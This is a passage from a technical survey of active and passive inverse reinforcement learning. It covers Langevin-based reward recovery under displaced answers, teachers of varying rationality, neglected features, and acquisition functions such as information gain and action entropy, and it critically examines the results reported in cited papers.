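The correction requires the learner to know how the displacements are distributed. If the kernel is narrow, assuming σ′ when the true value is σ does little harm, because it multiplies every gradient by about (σ′/σ)^N and so changes only the scale of the recovered reward, which was unknown anyway. But if the distribution of displacements varies from place to place, the learner overestimates the gradients in some regions and underestimates them in others, which distorts the shape of the reward. Inertia could easily have this effect,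 because a system that lags tends to answer from the side it came from, not from all around the requested point.

### The reward that a careless learner recovers

Suppose the learner ignores the displacement and treats every answer as the gradient at α. Its average gradient is then E[∇R(α + v)], which is exactly the gradient of

R_σ(α) = E[R(α + v)].

The samples converge to the distribution exp(κR_σ), so the learner recovers R_σ, the reward blurred by a Gaussian of width σ. More answers make the estimate of R_σ more precise but do not remove the blur.

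For R = cos θ, the blurred reward is exp(−σ²/2) cos θ. With σ = 1, the peaks stay in the right places but shrink to 61% of their height. Finer detail shrinks much more, and cos 3θ, which oscillates three times as fast, keeps only 1% of its height. A quadratic reward changes only by a constant, because its gradient is linear and the effects of opposite displacements on the gradient cancel.

Lower peaks don't matter to a learner that only wants the best setting, but blurring can also change which setting looks best. Let θ be the position at which the car passes the obstacle, in metres to the right of its centre. Passing 1 metre to either side is good and hitting the obstacle is bad, so let R be the sum of two Gaussian bumps of height 1 and width 0.5, centred at −1 and +1. With σ = 1, each bump widens to about 1.12 and the two merge into a single peak at 0. The careless learner concludes that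 the car should drive straight at the obstacle, where the true reward is 0.27, compared with 1.00 at 1 metre to either side.

The correction is possible only because the teacher reports θ. This is realistic for a machine that logs its own settings, but much less so for a person who misunderstood which policy to perform, since they presumably believe they performed the right one. The learner would have to infer from their behaviour which policy they actually performed.

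A learner that knows σ but not θ could try to sharpen the blurred reward afterwards. With σ = 1, it would have to multiply the cos θ part by 1.6 and the cos 3θ part by 90, which would also multiply any errors in its estimates of those parts by the same factors.

### The price of the correction

The weight on each answer, W = K_Δ(θ − α)/p(θ | α), is 1 on average, but with a narrow kernel most answers have a weight near zero and a few have a very large one. The second moment E[W²] measures this unevenness. As a rule of thumb, n answers with such weights are about as informative as n/E[W²] equally weighted ones.

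Krishnamurthy and Yin do not calculate this quantity, but for a Gaussian kernel it follows from a standard integral:

E[W²] = [1 − (1 − Δ²/σ²)²]^(−N/2).

When Δ is much smaller than σ, this is roughly (σ/Δ)^N / 2^(N/2). At σ/Δ = 10, it is 50 with two parameters and about 300 million with ten. The table lists this quantity alongside the remaining blur for σ = 1 and a reward that is a cosine in one of the parameters.

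| Kernel width Δ | Height of the recovered peaks | E[W²], two parameters | E[W²], ten parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2.3 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 13 | 340,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 50 | 320 million |

In the first row, the kernel and the displacement density are the same function, so every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing. A narrower kernel replaces a blur of width σ with one of width Δ, but the number of answers this requires grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A learner can get enough answers to use a narrow kernel when there are two parameters, but with ten, a sensible learner would probably accept a kernel about half as wide as the displacement density.

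The same drawback appears in the convergence proof for the passive algorithm, which requires μ/Δ^N to go to zero. As the kernel narrows, the learner must take far smaller steps, so it needs far more answers to cover the same distance.

### Learners that cannot choose the point

A passive learner receives gradients from wherever the teachers are. If those points are drawn from the starting density q, a kernel alone gives an average gradient of q(α)∇R(α), which is too steep where many teachers start and too shallow where few do. Krishnamurthy and Yin show that an ordinary Langevin walk with these gradients settles on a distribution that is hard to relate to R.

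They offer two remedies. One is to divide each gradient by q(α), much as the active learner divides by p(θ | α). The other, which is their main algorithm, keeps the gradients as they are and adjusts the rest of the walk:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + μ [K_Δ(θₖ − αₖ)(κ/2)∇rₖ(θₖ) + ∇q(αₖ)] q(αₖ) + √μ q(αₖ) wₖ.

The factor q(αₖ) scales both the uphill push and the noise, so the learner moves slowly where gradients are scarce. Walkers would tend to collect in these slow regions, but the term ∇q pushes them back out. Both remedies lead to samples from exp(κR) but require the learner to know q.

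The formula for E[W²] also shows how much a learner gains by asking, even if the answers are displaced. For a passive learner that divides by the density, σ is replaced by the spread of the teachers' starting points. Suppose there are ten parameters, the starting points have a spread of 1 and the kernel has a width of 0.1. E[W²] is then about 320 million at the centre of the starting distribution and higher further out. For an active learner with the same kernel and displacements of σ = 0.2, E[W²] is 62, so each answer is worth about five million times as much as a passive learner's, even though the request is imprecise.

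Krishnamurthy and Yin's *multi-kernel* algorithm is a passive method for problems with many parameters. At each step, the learner collects a pool of L gradients at points θ₁, …, θ_L and averages them with the weights

ωᵢ = exp(−‖θᵢ − α‖² / (2σ²)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖θⱼ − α‖² / (2σ²)).

The weights add up to 1, so the learner keeps updating even when no gradient is nearby, and it does not need to know q. But if every point in the pool is far from α, the nearest one still receives almost all the weight.

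With a very large pool and a small σ, the weighted average approaches the average gradient over a Gaussian cloud around α. An active learner with displaced answers receives gradients from such a cloud without having to pick them out of a pool. Krishnamurthy and Yin therefore describe active querying as an upper bound on the performance of the multi-kernel algorithm, though this is an informal comparison, not a theorem. An active learner that uses a very narrow kernel could do worse, because its few large weights would make its steps erratic.

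Two other ways to speed up passive learning have been tested. Running several learners on the same stream of gradients helped very little when the number of dimensions, N, was high, unless there were on the order of 2^N learners. Adding a rotation to each gradient step, using a skew-symmetric matrix, made the walk converge faster in tests, but the computation per step then grows with N² instead of N. The rotation could be worthwhile if answers are scarce and computing power is plentiful.

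### Tests with two parameters

Krishnamurthy and Yin first tested the passive algorithm on a two-parameter statistical problem whose reward has two peaks. They describe 100,000 simulated teachers, each starting at a random point and taking 100 gradient steps, or 10 million gradients in total. The learner used a Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.1. For comparison, they ran classical Langevin dynamics, in which the learner receives each gradient at exactly the point it requests.

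They compared the two sets of samples one parameter at a time, using the variational distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. Averaged over 100 runs, the distance was 0.0122 for one parameter and 0.0202 for the other. So the passive learner's probabilities for either parameter were, on average, within about 2 percentage points of those it would have found by choosing its points freely.

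It is unclear what the simulated teachers did. The program in the paper's appendix draws a new random point for every gradient, so its teachers never climb for more than one step. This fits the proof, which assumes that the points follow the starting density. Teachers that climbed for 100 steps would spend more time near the peaks than that density implies, and the algorithm does not correct for this.

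Krishnamurthy's monograph adds a comparison with the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, an established method used here as the ground truth. In this version, the reward is the logarithm of a posterior distribution given a fixed set of 100 observations.

| Distance from the Metropolis–Hastings samples | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Langevin, gradients at the chosen point | 0.0213 | 0.0229 |
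| Passive Langevin | 0.0264 | 0.0305 |

Letting the learner choose the points freely reduced the distance by about a fifth for the first parameter and a quarter for the second. Most of the error therefore remained, and it probably came from the finite step size and the noise in the gradients. With two parameters and millions of gradients, a learner gains little by choosing where to ask. The calculation of E[W²] suggests that the gain would be much larger with ten parameters, but this test cannot confirm that. The test also included no answers given at a different point from the one requested.

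Another small test used a Markov decision process with two states, two actions and a limit on an average cost. A policy consists of two probabilities, one for each state. The multi-kernel learner, which did not know the dynamics, took 100,000 steps with a pool of 50 gradients at each. Its samples traced the same C-shaped ridge of good policies as an exact calculation, although Krishnamurthy and Yin compared the two only in plots.

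### The active algorithm with 124 parameters

Krishnamurthy and Yin ran the active algorithm once, on a much larger problem. The teachers were fitting a logistic regression with 124 parameters, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label, to a public dataset of 32,651 records. The learner went through the dataset ten times, or 326,510 steps, with displacements of σ = 0.1. The multi-kernel learner used a pool of 100 gradients at each step, and classical Langevin dynamics again served as the ground truth.

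For each parameter, the experiment measured the distance between the learner's samples and the ground truth. The active and multi-kernel algorithms performed similarly. For the one parameter whose distribution is shown in full, both were close to the truth. A "naive" learner, which used gradients from other points without any kernel, did very poorly.

The active learner needed one gradient per step and the multi-kernel learner needed 100, so the active learner reached similar accuracy with about 1% as many gradients. It still needed 326,510 answers, far more than any person could give. This kind of method suits a machine that can compute gradients easily. The example of a person misunderstanding a robot's request motivates the method but was not tested.

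The run is also only weak evidence that the correction for displacement works. Krishnamurthy and Yin do not state the kernel width Δ for the active learner. With 124 parameters and a Gaussian kernel half as wide as the displacements, E[W²] would be about 10²², and 326,510 answers would be worth less than one. If the kernel was Gaussian, it must have been nearly as wide as the displacements, and at that width the correction does almost nothing.

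The naive learner's failure does not settle the matter either. At σ = 0.1, ignoring the displacement lowers the peaks of a cosine by only 0.5%, so a naive learner should have done well with answers from points that close to the ones it requested. Krishnamurthy and Yin do not specify where its gradients were evaluated. Random points unrelated to α would explain the poor result.

The multi-kernel result is puzzling for a similar reason. The pool came from a standard Gaussian in 124 dimensions, where the nearest of 100 points is typically more than 9 units from any given α, while the active learner's answers came from about 1.1 units away. If the two learners did equally well despite this difference, either the gradients in this problem don't depend much on where the teacher measures them, or the comparison was too coarse to show the effect. A test of the correction would need displacements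 large enough to blur the reward visibly, a stated kernel width, and a naive learner that receives the same displaced answers.

Inertia is also unlikely to cause displacements this large in such a run. The learner's noise moves each parameter by only about 0.016 per step, while the displacement is typically 0.1. Even a system that could not jump might keep up with requests that move this slowly.

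### How close the samples come in a finite time

The convergence proofs describe what happens as the steps become infinitely small and the run infinitely long. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, bound the error after k steps of a fixed size μ. They measure it by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move the learner's distribution to turn it into the target exp(κR). For the passive algorithm, this distance is at most of the order of

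kμ√μ + exp(−kμ).

The first term is the error from taking steps of finite size, which builds up with every step. The second is the influence of the starting point, which fades as the run goes on. For a fixed step size, the bound therefore falls at first and later rises. The rise may come from the method of proof, so the samples do not necessarily get worse.

To guarantee a smaller error, the learner has to take smaller steps and more of them. If we leave out the constants and set each term equal to a target y, the number of steps is (ln(1/y))³/y². This gives about 1,200 steps for y = 0.1 and about 980,000 for y = 0.01, so a tenfold improvement requires about 800 times as many gradients. These figures show only how the number grows, because the constants depend on the kernel, the number of parameters and the reward, and could be very large. A second theorem covers the last stage, in which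 the learner turns its samples into an estimate of the reward. With suitable settings, the error of that estimate is as small as desired with high probability.

The bounds also require that the teacher's average gradient stays above some minimum size, that its gradients keep varying, that its settings do not drift without limit, and that the learner knows the distribution of the teacher's starting points. The first condition excludes a teacher that reaches a peak and stays there, because its gradients would shrink to zero and leave the learner nothing more to learn from. Snow and Krishnamurthy therefore model a teacher that starts again at a new random point whenever its gradient becomes small. An active learner could avoid the problem by asking about points away from the peak, but their theorems do not cover active learning or displaced answers.

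A fixed step size helps when the reward changes, because the learner never stops adjusting. Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse a reward that jumps at random between several forms. If the jumps are rare compared with the learner's movement, the learner can treat the reward as constant between them. If they are very frequent, it recovers an average of the forms, weighted by how often each occurs. If the two speeds are similar, the learner follows the current form but may not have time to settle before the next jump.

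## Teachers whose reliability varies

In the error models so far, each teacher has one fixed rationality level. Real teachers improve with practice, differ from one another, and attend to some parts of a task more than others. Modeling this variation can help a learner avoid recovering the wrong reward and choose better questions.

### Teachers who are still learning

A walker who has just moved to the area does not know how unpleasant the mud is, so their first choices are based on a guess about the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that watches such a teacher and revises its estimate of the reward after every action. The paper considers two models of the teacher.

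In the *no-regret* model, the teacher's total regret over T steps is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. If f(T) = √T, for example, the average regret per step is at most 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. The model includes no assumptions about how the teacher explores or which mistakes they make.

In the other model, the teacher follows the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β but applies it to their own current estimate of the reward, R̂ₜ:

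P(a at step t) ∝ exp(β R̂ₜ(a)).

The estimates improve over time, in that their total error over T steps also grows more slowly than T. With several states, estimated Q-values replace estimated rewards.

For a no-regret teacher in a single state, the learner can assume that the teacher's last action was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner following this rule loses at most 1 + f(T) in total, because it repeats the teacher's choices one step late and can lose at most 1 on its first guess. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the bound to several states, but only for environments without irreversible mistakes. If the learner's first guess took it into a pit it couldn't leave, it would keep losing reward there even though the teacher never fell in.

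The learner may never be able to identify the rest of the reward. A teacher who always takes action 1 has no regret if action 1 has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, and also has no regret if all actions have the same reward. The teacher's actions are identical in both cases, so no method can guarantee that the learner's average error in the reward will shrink.

A Boltzmann teacher occasionally takes actions it believes are worse, so the learner can estimate the reward from how often the teacher takes each action. Early mistakes still affect the estimate, but less as the learner observes more actions. Suppose the reward for stepping into the mud is higher by 1 and β is 2, but for the first 10 trips the walker believes the reward is lower by 1. The learner would estimate the difference in reward at about 0.71 after 100 trips and 0.96 after 1,000.

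Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works in general. If the teacher's summed errors grow like √T, the learner's average error falls at nearly 1/√T. However, the error bound is also divided by the probability of the rarest action, which can be tiny. The bound is then too loose to be useful until the run is extremely long.

| What the learner tries to recover | No-regret teacher | Boltzmann teacher with improving estimates |
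|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved for one state | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann policy for the true reward | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The rewards or Q-values, up to a constant in each state | Impossible in general | Proved |

The result for learning the full reward is proved, while the results for finding the best action are conjectures about specific bounds that do not depend on the rarest action. With one state, the proved result already implies a weaker guarantee for the best action. If every estimated reward is wrong by at most e, the action with the highest estimate has a true reward at most 2e below the best.

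The learner in these results only watches, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what it could gain by acting through the teacher. Choosing questions would at least avoid the problem in the example of the teacher who always takes action 1, because the learner could withhold that action and ask for a choice between actions 2 and 3. It could also wait to ask questions until the teacher has some experience, or repeat an early question later and discard the first answer.

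A learner cannot discover a preference by asking about it if the teacher has not yet formed it. If the walker has never stepped into mud, the learner has to ask them to try it first and then ask what they prefer. An active learner that assumes a fixed β also risks concentrating its questions on unfamiliar situations, because it is most uncertain about them, even though the teacher often understands these situations least.

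### Why a less rational teacher can be more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that when several teachers share the same reward but differ in β, the most reliable teacher is often not the best one to ask. The paper's learner knows every teacher's β and receives a random pair of options. It calculates how accurate its posterior would be, on average, after each teacher's answer, and asks the teacher for whom that average is highest.

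The muddy fork shows why β can be too high. In the first case, the penalty for mud is either 2 or 4, so the learner does not know which route is better. In the second, the penalty is either 1 or 2.5, so the learner knows that stepping in the mud is better but not by how much. Whether the penalty is 1 or 2.5 determines the better route on the map with two muddy squares. The table gives the probability that the learner identifies the true penalty after one answer, starting from 50%.

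| Teacher's β | Which route is better? (penalty 2 or 4) | By how much? (penalty 1 or 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 58% |
| 1 | 73% | 63% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50.3% |

The teacher with β = 10 is ideal for the first question but almost useless for the second, because in that one they step into the mud more than 99% of the time under either penalty.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a measure, the Fisher information, that makes the trade-off exact. For the size of the gap between two options, one answer provides

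β² p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the teacher picks the better option. The standard error after n answers is roughly 1 divided by the square root of n times this amount. The factor β² favours reliable teachers, while p(1 − p) goes to zero as mistakes disappear. The product is largest when β times the gap is about 2.4, at which point the teacher is wrong about 8% of the time. For a gap of 1, one answer provides 0.44 at β = 2.4, 0.059 at β = 0.5 and 0.0045 at β = 10. A teacher who is wrong 38% of the time therefore provides 13 times as much information about the size of the gap as one who is almost never wrong.

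Barnett and colleagues tested their method on simulated restaurant recommendations. The reward depended on cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant was vegan-friendly, and the 21 teachers had β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. Each run had 100 questions, and the experiment was repeated with 100 different true rewards. The learner that chose its teacher ended with a more accurate posterior than learners that always asked the most rational teacher, always asked the teacher with β = 1, or picked one at random. It started with highly rational teachers, to learn which features were good or bad, and moved to less rational ones as it began to measure how much each feature mattered.

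This advantage depends on knowing β, because an estimate of β that is 20% too high makes the estimated gap 17% too low. It also disappears if the teacher's mistakes are random slips. Liu and colleagues also prove that the most rational teacher need not be the most informative, and suggest that people other than lawyers should therefore help judge answers to legal questions. This suggestion goes further than the theorem, which assumes that everyone shares one reward and that the learner knows how reliable each person is. If nobody has measured a teacher's errors, the sensible default is still to ask the more reliable person.

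### Choosing whom to ask and when

Asking also takes time and money that the learner could spend on acting. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes this cost. At each step, the learner either acts, earning a reward it cannot see, or pays to ask one of several teachers to compare two outcomes. The learner plans several steps ahead by simulating possible futures, so it asks only if the answer is likely to improve later actions enough to justify the cost.

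In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can query three professors about which kinds of paper are most relevant. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has mostly application papers and another mostly benchmark papers. The first is the better recommendation, but the second would be better if application papers scored 6, so the program has to learn the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

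Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of this task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The planning learner earned more discounted reward and estimated the relevance scores more accurately than learners that explored for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped asking. If the planning learner could choose when to ask but not which teacher to ask, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

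The comparison with fixed schedules overstates the planning learner's advantage, because those schedules relied on the professor with β = 0.01. Even when comparing application papers with theory papers, that professor is right only 52% of the time. Freedman and colleagues say that this professor can sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50. That is true in principle for measuring gaps, but by the formula above, measuring one to within 1 point would take about 40,000 answers. The clearer result is that choosing the teacher matters when one of them answers almost at random.

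The planning learner takes each β as given, so Freedman and colleagues add a separate step to estimate it. The learner asks every teacher to make the same comparison. The gap is then the same for all of them, so their relative reliability can be estimated from how often each answers correctly. Estimating the absolute values of β again requires knowing the gap.

In simulation, with true reliability values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues describe as accurate. But they rescaled the larger estimate to exactly 1, so nearly all the error was in the smaller one. That estimate was typically off by at least 0.25, enough to make an almost random teacher look a quarter as reliable as the good one.

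Later work estimates reliability and preferences together. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses expectation-maximisation, the method that Shahryari and Doshi used for hidden actions. It alternates between inferring the true answer to each comparison and counting how often each person gives that answer. This doesn't require a known gap, but several people must answer the same questions, and if most of them make the same mistake, the method will infer the wrong answer.

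Liu and colleagues let each teacher's β vary by topic. At each step, their learner picks the question and teacher that together most increase the total information about the reward's parameters. In a simulation with five parameters, 20 teachers and 1,000 answers, the average error in the parameters was 1.25 when the learner chose both the question and the teacher, 1.48 when it chose only questions, 2.16 when it chose only teachers, and 3.30 when it chose neither. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also treats the value of a question as depending on who answers it.

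Liu and colleagues also used 42,306 comparisons derived from people's ratings of chatbot responses. The raters were divided into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They fitted the reward and all the β values together before selecting 5,000 answers. Fixing the β of a single group would have been enough to set the scale, but they set every group's β to 1 on one topic, which assumes that all groups are equally reliable there.

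The learned reward then picked the best of two to four responses to each question. Its picks had an average human rating of 69.7 to 69.8 when the learner had chosen both questions and teachers, compared with 68.7 to 69.3 when both had been chosen at random. Choosing only questions did worse than choosing at random, and choosing only teachers helped in one of two settings. The gains on real ratings were a point or less, much smaller than the gains in simulation.

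In its main experiments, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses simulated answers that always favour the better trajectory. On comparisons from many real people, none of the methods it tested did better by choosing questions than by asking them at random. Differences between the people may explain this, but the cause is uncertain because no method predicted their answers well.

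### Parts of the reward that the teacher neglected

A single teacher can also be careful about one part of a task and careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright but lets its distance from a laptop vary, although they care about both. Merker and colleagues model this with a separate β for each feature of the task:

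P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory and wᵢ is its weight in the reward.

The teacher's behaviour depends on each feature's reliability βᵢ and weight wᵢ only through their product, βᵢwᵢ. An error in a single overall β changes the scale of the inferred reward, whereas an error in one feature's β changes how the features trade off. Suppose both weights are 1, with β = 2 for keeping the cup upright and β = 0.2 for distance from the laptop. A learner that assumes β = 2 for both will infer a weight of 0.1 for distance from the laptop, and its robot will pass too close to the laptop.

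The learner looks for neglected features in three steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare the variation with that of simulated teachers who attend to the feature and others who ignore it.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to find the most probable set of neglected features.

A feature that the teacher doesn't care about will vary as much as a neglected one, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When the learner combines the old and new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the named feature in the new ones and a low β to the others.

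Merker and colleagues tested this with twelve people and a real robot arm. They measured how much the participants' new demonstrations improved the true reward of the trajectories the learner preferred, as a fraction of the available range. The change was −0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance, −0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour, and +0.021 when it named the feature. The gain depended on the separate β values. Without them, demonstrations for a named feature also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When all three conditions used separate β values, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which feature each demonstration was about, and this information was available only because the robot had named the feature in its request.

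In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers use this diagnosis to choose comparisons, so the person no longer has to demonstrate what they found hard to demonstrate. The learner edits the posterior it formed from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and moves the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so a standard rule that picks the most informative comparison will select comparisons about them.

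The simulations used two scenes in which a robot arm carried a cup or a kitchen utensil past a person and other objects. Each simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. For comparison, a standard active learner kept the unedited posterior. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, results with the edited posterior were 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions. The standard learner did worse because its initial posterior was wrong about the neglected features, and it had to use its first questions to correct those errors.

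The method depends on correctly diagnosing which features the teacher neglected. If the learner mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards a good estimate and starts with a worse reward. In a study with 12 people, editing the posterior improved the results, but the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis.

They also tested telling the teacher to consider only the neglected features when comparing trajectories. With one neglected feature, this helped at first, but the simulated results later declined because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. A learner should probably widen the instruction after the first few questions, although they have not tested this.

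### Repeating the question, changing the teacher or changing the question

Repeating a question helps when the errors are independent. If each answer is right 73% of the time, the majority of three is right 82% of the time. But a person who hears the same question twice in a row will probably remember their first answer, so the learner should space the repeats out or ask different people. Repeats don't correct consistent misjudgements, and they are unlikely to help with a neglected feature. The unguided demonstrations in the robot study, which come close to testing this, made the result slightly worse.

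Changing the teacher makes sense when the errors are consistent and particular to one person, or when the learner needs a different level of reliability. Price matters too. Freedman and colleagues applied their method to a simulated vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were medical tests for COVID-19. A symptom survey had a β of 0.36 and cost $1.20, while a laboratory test had a β of 2.54 and cost $62. When two options are almost equally good, the information in an answer is close to β²/4, so one laboratory test provides about as much information as 50 surveys, which would cost $60. This equivalence holds only if the surveys' errors are independent, and all 50 would miss an infected patient without symptoms.

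If every available teacher has trouble demonstrating the same feature or tends to overlook it, the learner should change the question, either by naming the feature or by asking for a comparison instead of a demonstration.

Asking the same question a few times, spaced apart, can help the learner work out why a teacher is unreliable. If the answers vary without a trend, the problem is probably noise, and more repeats or a steadier teacher will help. If the answers agree with one another but conflict with the teacher's answers to other questions, the learner should try another teacher or another kind of question. If later answers consistently differ from early ones, the teacher may still be learning, and the learner should give the later answers more weight.

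## Choosing the next question when answers are noisy

An active learner needs an *acquisition function*, a rule that scores every possible question. The learner asks the highest-scoring question, updates its posterior and scores the questions again. The simplest score is the learner's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer. This works well if the teacher always takes the single best action, because the learner is then uncertain about the answer only when it is uncertain about the reward. A noisy teacher's randomness also makes the answers uncertain, so a learner that uses this score can keep asking a question whose answers give it no information about the reward.

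### Two sources of uncertainty about an answer

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If the possible answers y have probabilities p(y), their entropy in bits is

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. When the learner doesn't know the reward R, the entropy of the teacher's answer has two parts:

H(y) = I(y; R) + E[H(y | R)].

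The last term is the entropy that would remain in the answer, on average, if the learner knew the reward. It comes from the teacher's randomness, and asking questions cannot reduce it. The other term, I(y; R), is the *mutual information* between the answer and the reward. It is also called the *expected information gain*, because it equals how much the answer will reduce the entropy of the learner's beliefs about R on average.

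The idea is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) traces the quantity to work by Lindley in 1956 and lists its other names, including "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) uses the same split to choose training data for neural networks that predict noisy outcomes. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies it to an expert who sometimes gives wrong answers to questions about a causal graph.

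The walker's choices at three forks show why the split matters. Each fork has its own patch of mud, and the dry path has a total penalty of 3 as before.

- At the first fork, the learner knows that the mud costs exactly 3. The two routes are equally good, so the walker takes each with probability 0.5. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from the walker's randomness, and the information gain is 0.
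- At the second fork, the mud costs either 2 or 4, with equal probability. The learner again predicts each route with probability 0.5, so the entropy is again 1 bit. But if the learner knew the cost, it could predict the choice of a walker with β = 2 correctly 88% of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.53. The information gain is therefore 0.47 bits.
- The third fork is the same as the second, but the walker there is tired and has a β of 0.5. Knowing the cost would allow the learner to predict the choice only 62% of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.96. The information gain is 0.04 bits.

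A learner that scores questions only by the entropy of the answer gives the three forks the same score, although one is useless and another is about ten times as informative as the third.

Learners that ask for comparisons can make the same mistake. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes *volume removal*, a method that favours questions whose possible answers are all equally likely. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that this method can show the person two identical trajectories. The person has to guess, so both answers are equally likely and the question gets a top score. The method can also choose trajectories that differ but are almost impossible to tell apart. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the randomness that the person's difficulty in answering adds to the answer. In tests of both methods, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources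 of Human Feedback* (2020) found fewer wrong answers when information gain chose the questions, especially early on.

Information gain favours questions on which different rewards predict different answers, each with some confidence. Even an easy question is uninformative if its answer is certain in advance, because that answer has no entropy.

### Action entropy and the jail state

Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a score for whole trajectories in 2023. The learner predicts how the teacher would act from a starting state s₀ and adds up the entropy of the predicted action at every step:

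score(s₀) = E[Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ)].

The predicted action probabilities are averages over the posterior, so this *action entropy* contains both kinds of uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues built an environment in which it fails completely. The learner has to find the penalties for mud, water and lava on a 6 × 6 grid with a goal worth 100. One corner is a "jail" that the teacher can never leave. All five actions (four moves and staying put) have the same effect there.

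A Boltzmann-rational teacher in the jail picks each action with probability 1/5, whatever the reward. The entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions. A trajectory that starts in the jail stays there, so it has the maximum entropy at every step. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration from the jail. The demonstration contains no information about the reward, so the posterior and the scores don't change. The learner will keep asking about the jail forever, and in the experiments it never asked about anything else.

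The problem also occurs in less extreme cases than a jail. If the learner asks for single actions, a state with three equally good actions has an entropy of 1.58 bits, which is more than the 1 bit at a state where one of two actions is best and the learner doesn't know which. States where the task has ended also cause the problem if the learner is allowed to ask about them, because no action there has any effect.

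On grids with random rewards, choosing questions by action entropy worked at first but brought little improvement after about 50 questions. Early on, much of the uncertainty about an answer comes from not knowing the reward, so entropy is a reasonable guide. As the learner becomes more certain of the reward, more of the entropy comes from the teacher's randomness, and the learner asks mostly about states with several similarly good actions.

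### Policy entropy

The first score for active inverse reinforcement learning, by Lopes, Melo and Montesano in 2009, does not have this weakness. It measures how uncertain the learner is about the teacher's action *probabilities*, not about the action itself. For each state, the learner

1. draws a set of rewards from its posterior;
2. calculates the probability of each action under each reward;
3. sorts these probabilities into buckets, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on;
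4. computes the entropy of the resulting distribution over buckets.

In the jail, every reward gives the same probabilities, so the *policy entropy* is 0.

Bajgar and colleagues object that the score can be high where the learner already knows what to do. In their example, the teacher has β = 2 and each of two states offers two actions. In state A, action 1 earns 5 or 7 with equal probability and action 2 earns 1, so action 1 is certainly better. In state B, each action independently earns 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so either could be better. The teacher's two possible policies in state A are equally likely, which gives a policy entropy of 1.0. State B has a policy entropy of 0.860, so the learner asks about state A, where the answer cannot improve its behaviour.

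The example works only if the learner treats the two policies in state A as different. They give action 1 probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.999994, which fall into the same bucket if there are ten, as in Bajgar and colleagues' experiments. The policy entropy of state A would then be 0, and the learner would correctly ask about state B. The objection still holds, because a small change fixes the example. If action 1 in state A earns either 1.25 or 2, it is still certainly better, but its probabilities are 0.62 and 0.88. These fall into different buckets, so the score is again 1.0.

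Policy entropy also overstates how much the learner will find out about the reward from one answer. It measures the information the learner would gain from seeing the teacher's exact action probabilities, which would take an unlimited number of answers. In the original example, one answer provides about 0.00015 bits in state A, because the teacher will almost certainly take action 1 under both rewards, and 0.085 bits in state B. In the repaired version, one answer in state A provides 0.067 bits. So even if the only goal is to learn the reward, it is better to ask about state B in both versions.

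### Binary search with wrong answers

A different approach, *generalised binary search*, starts with a finite list of candidate rewards. The learner repeatedly asks the question that divides the remaining candidates most evenly and discards those that the answer contradicts. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, note that this method is nearly optimal when answers are noiseless, and show that it can perform very poorly when they are noisy. One danger is that a single wrong answer permanently eliminates the true reward.

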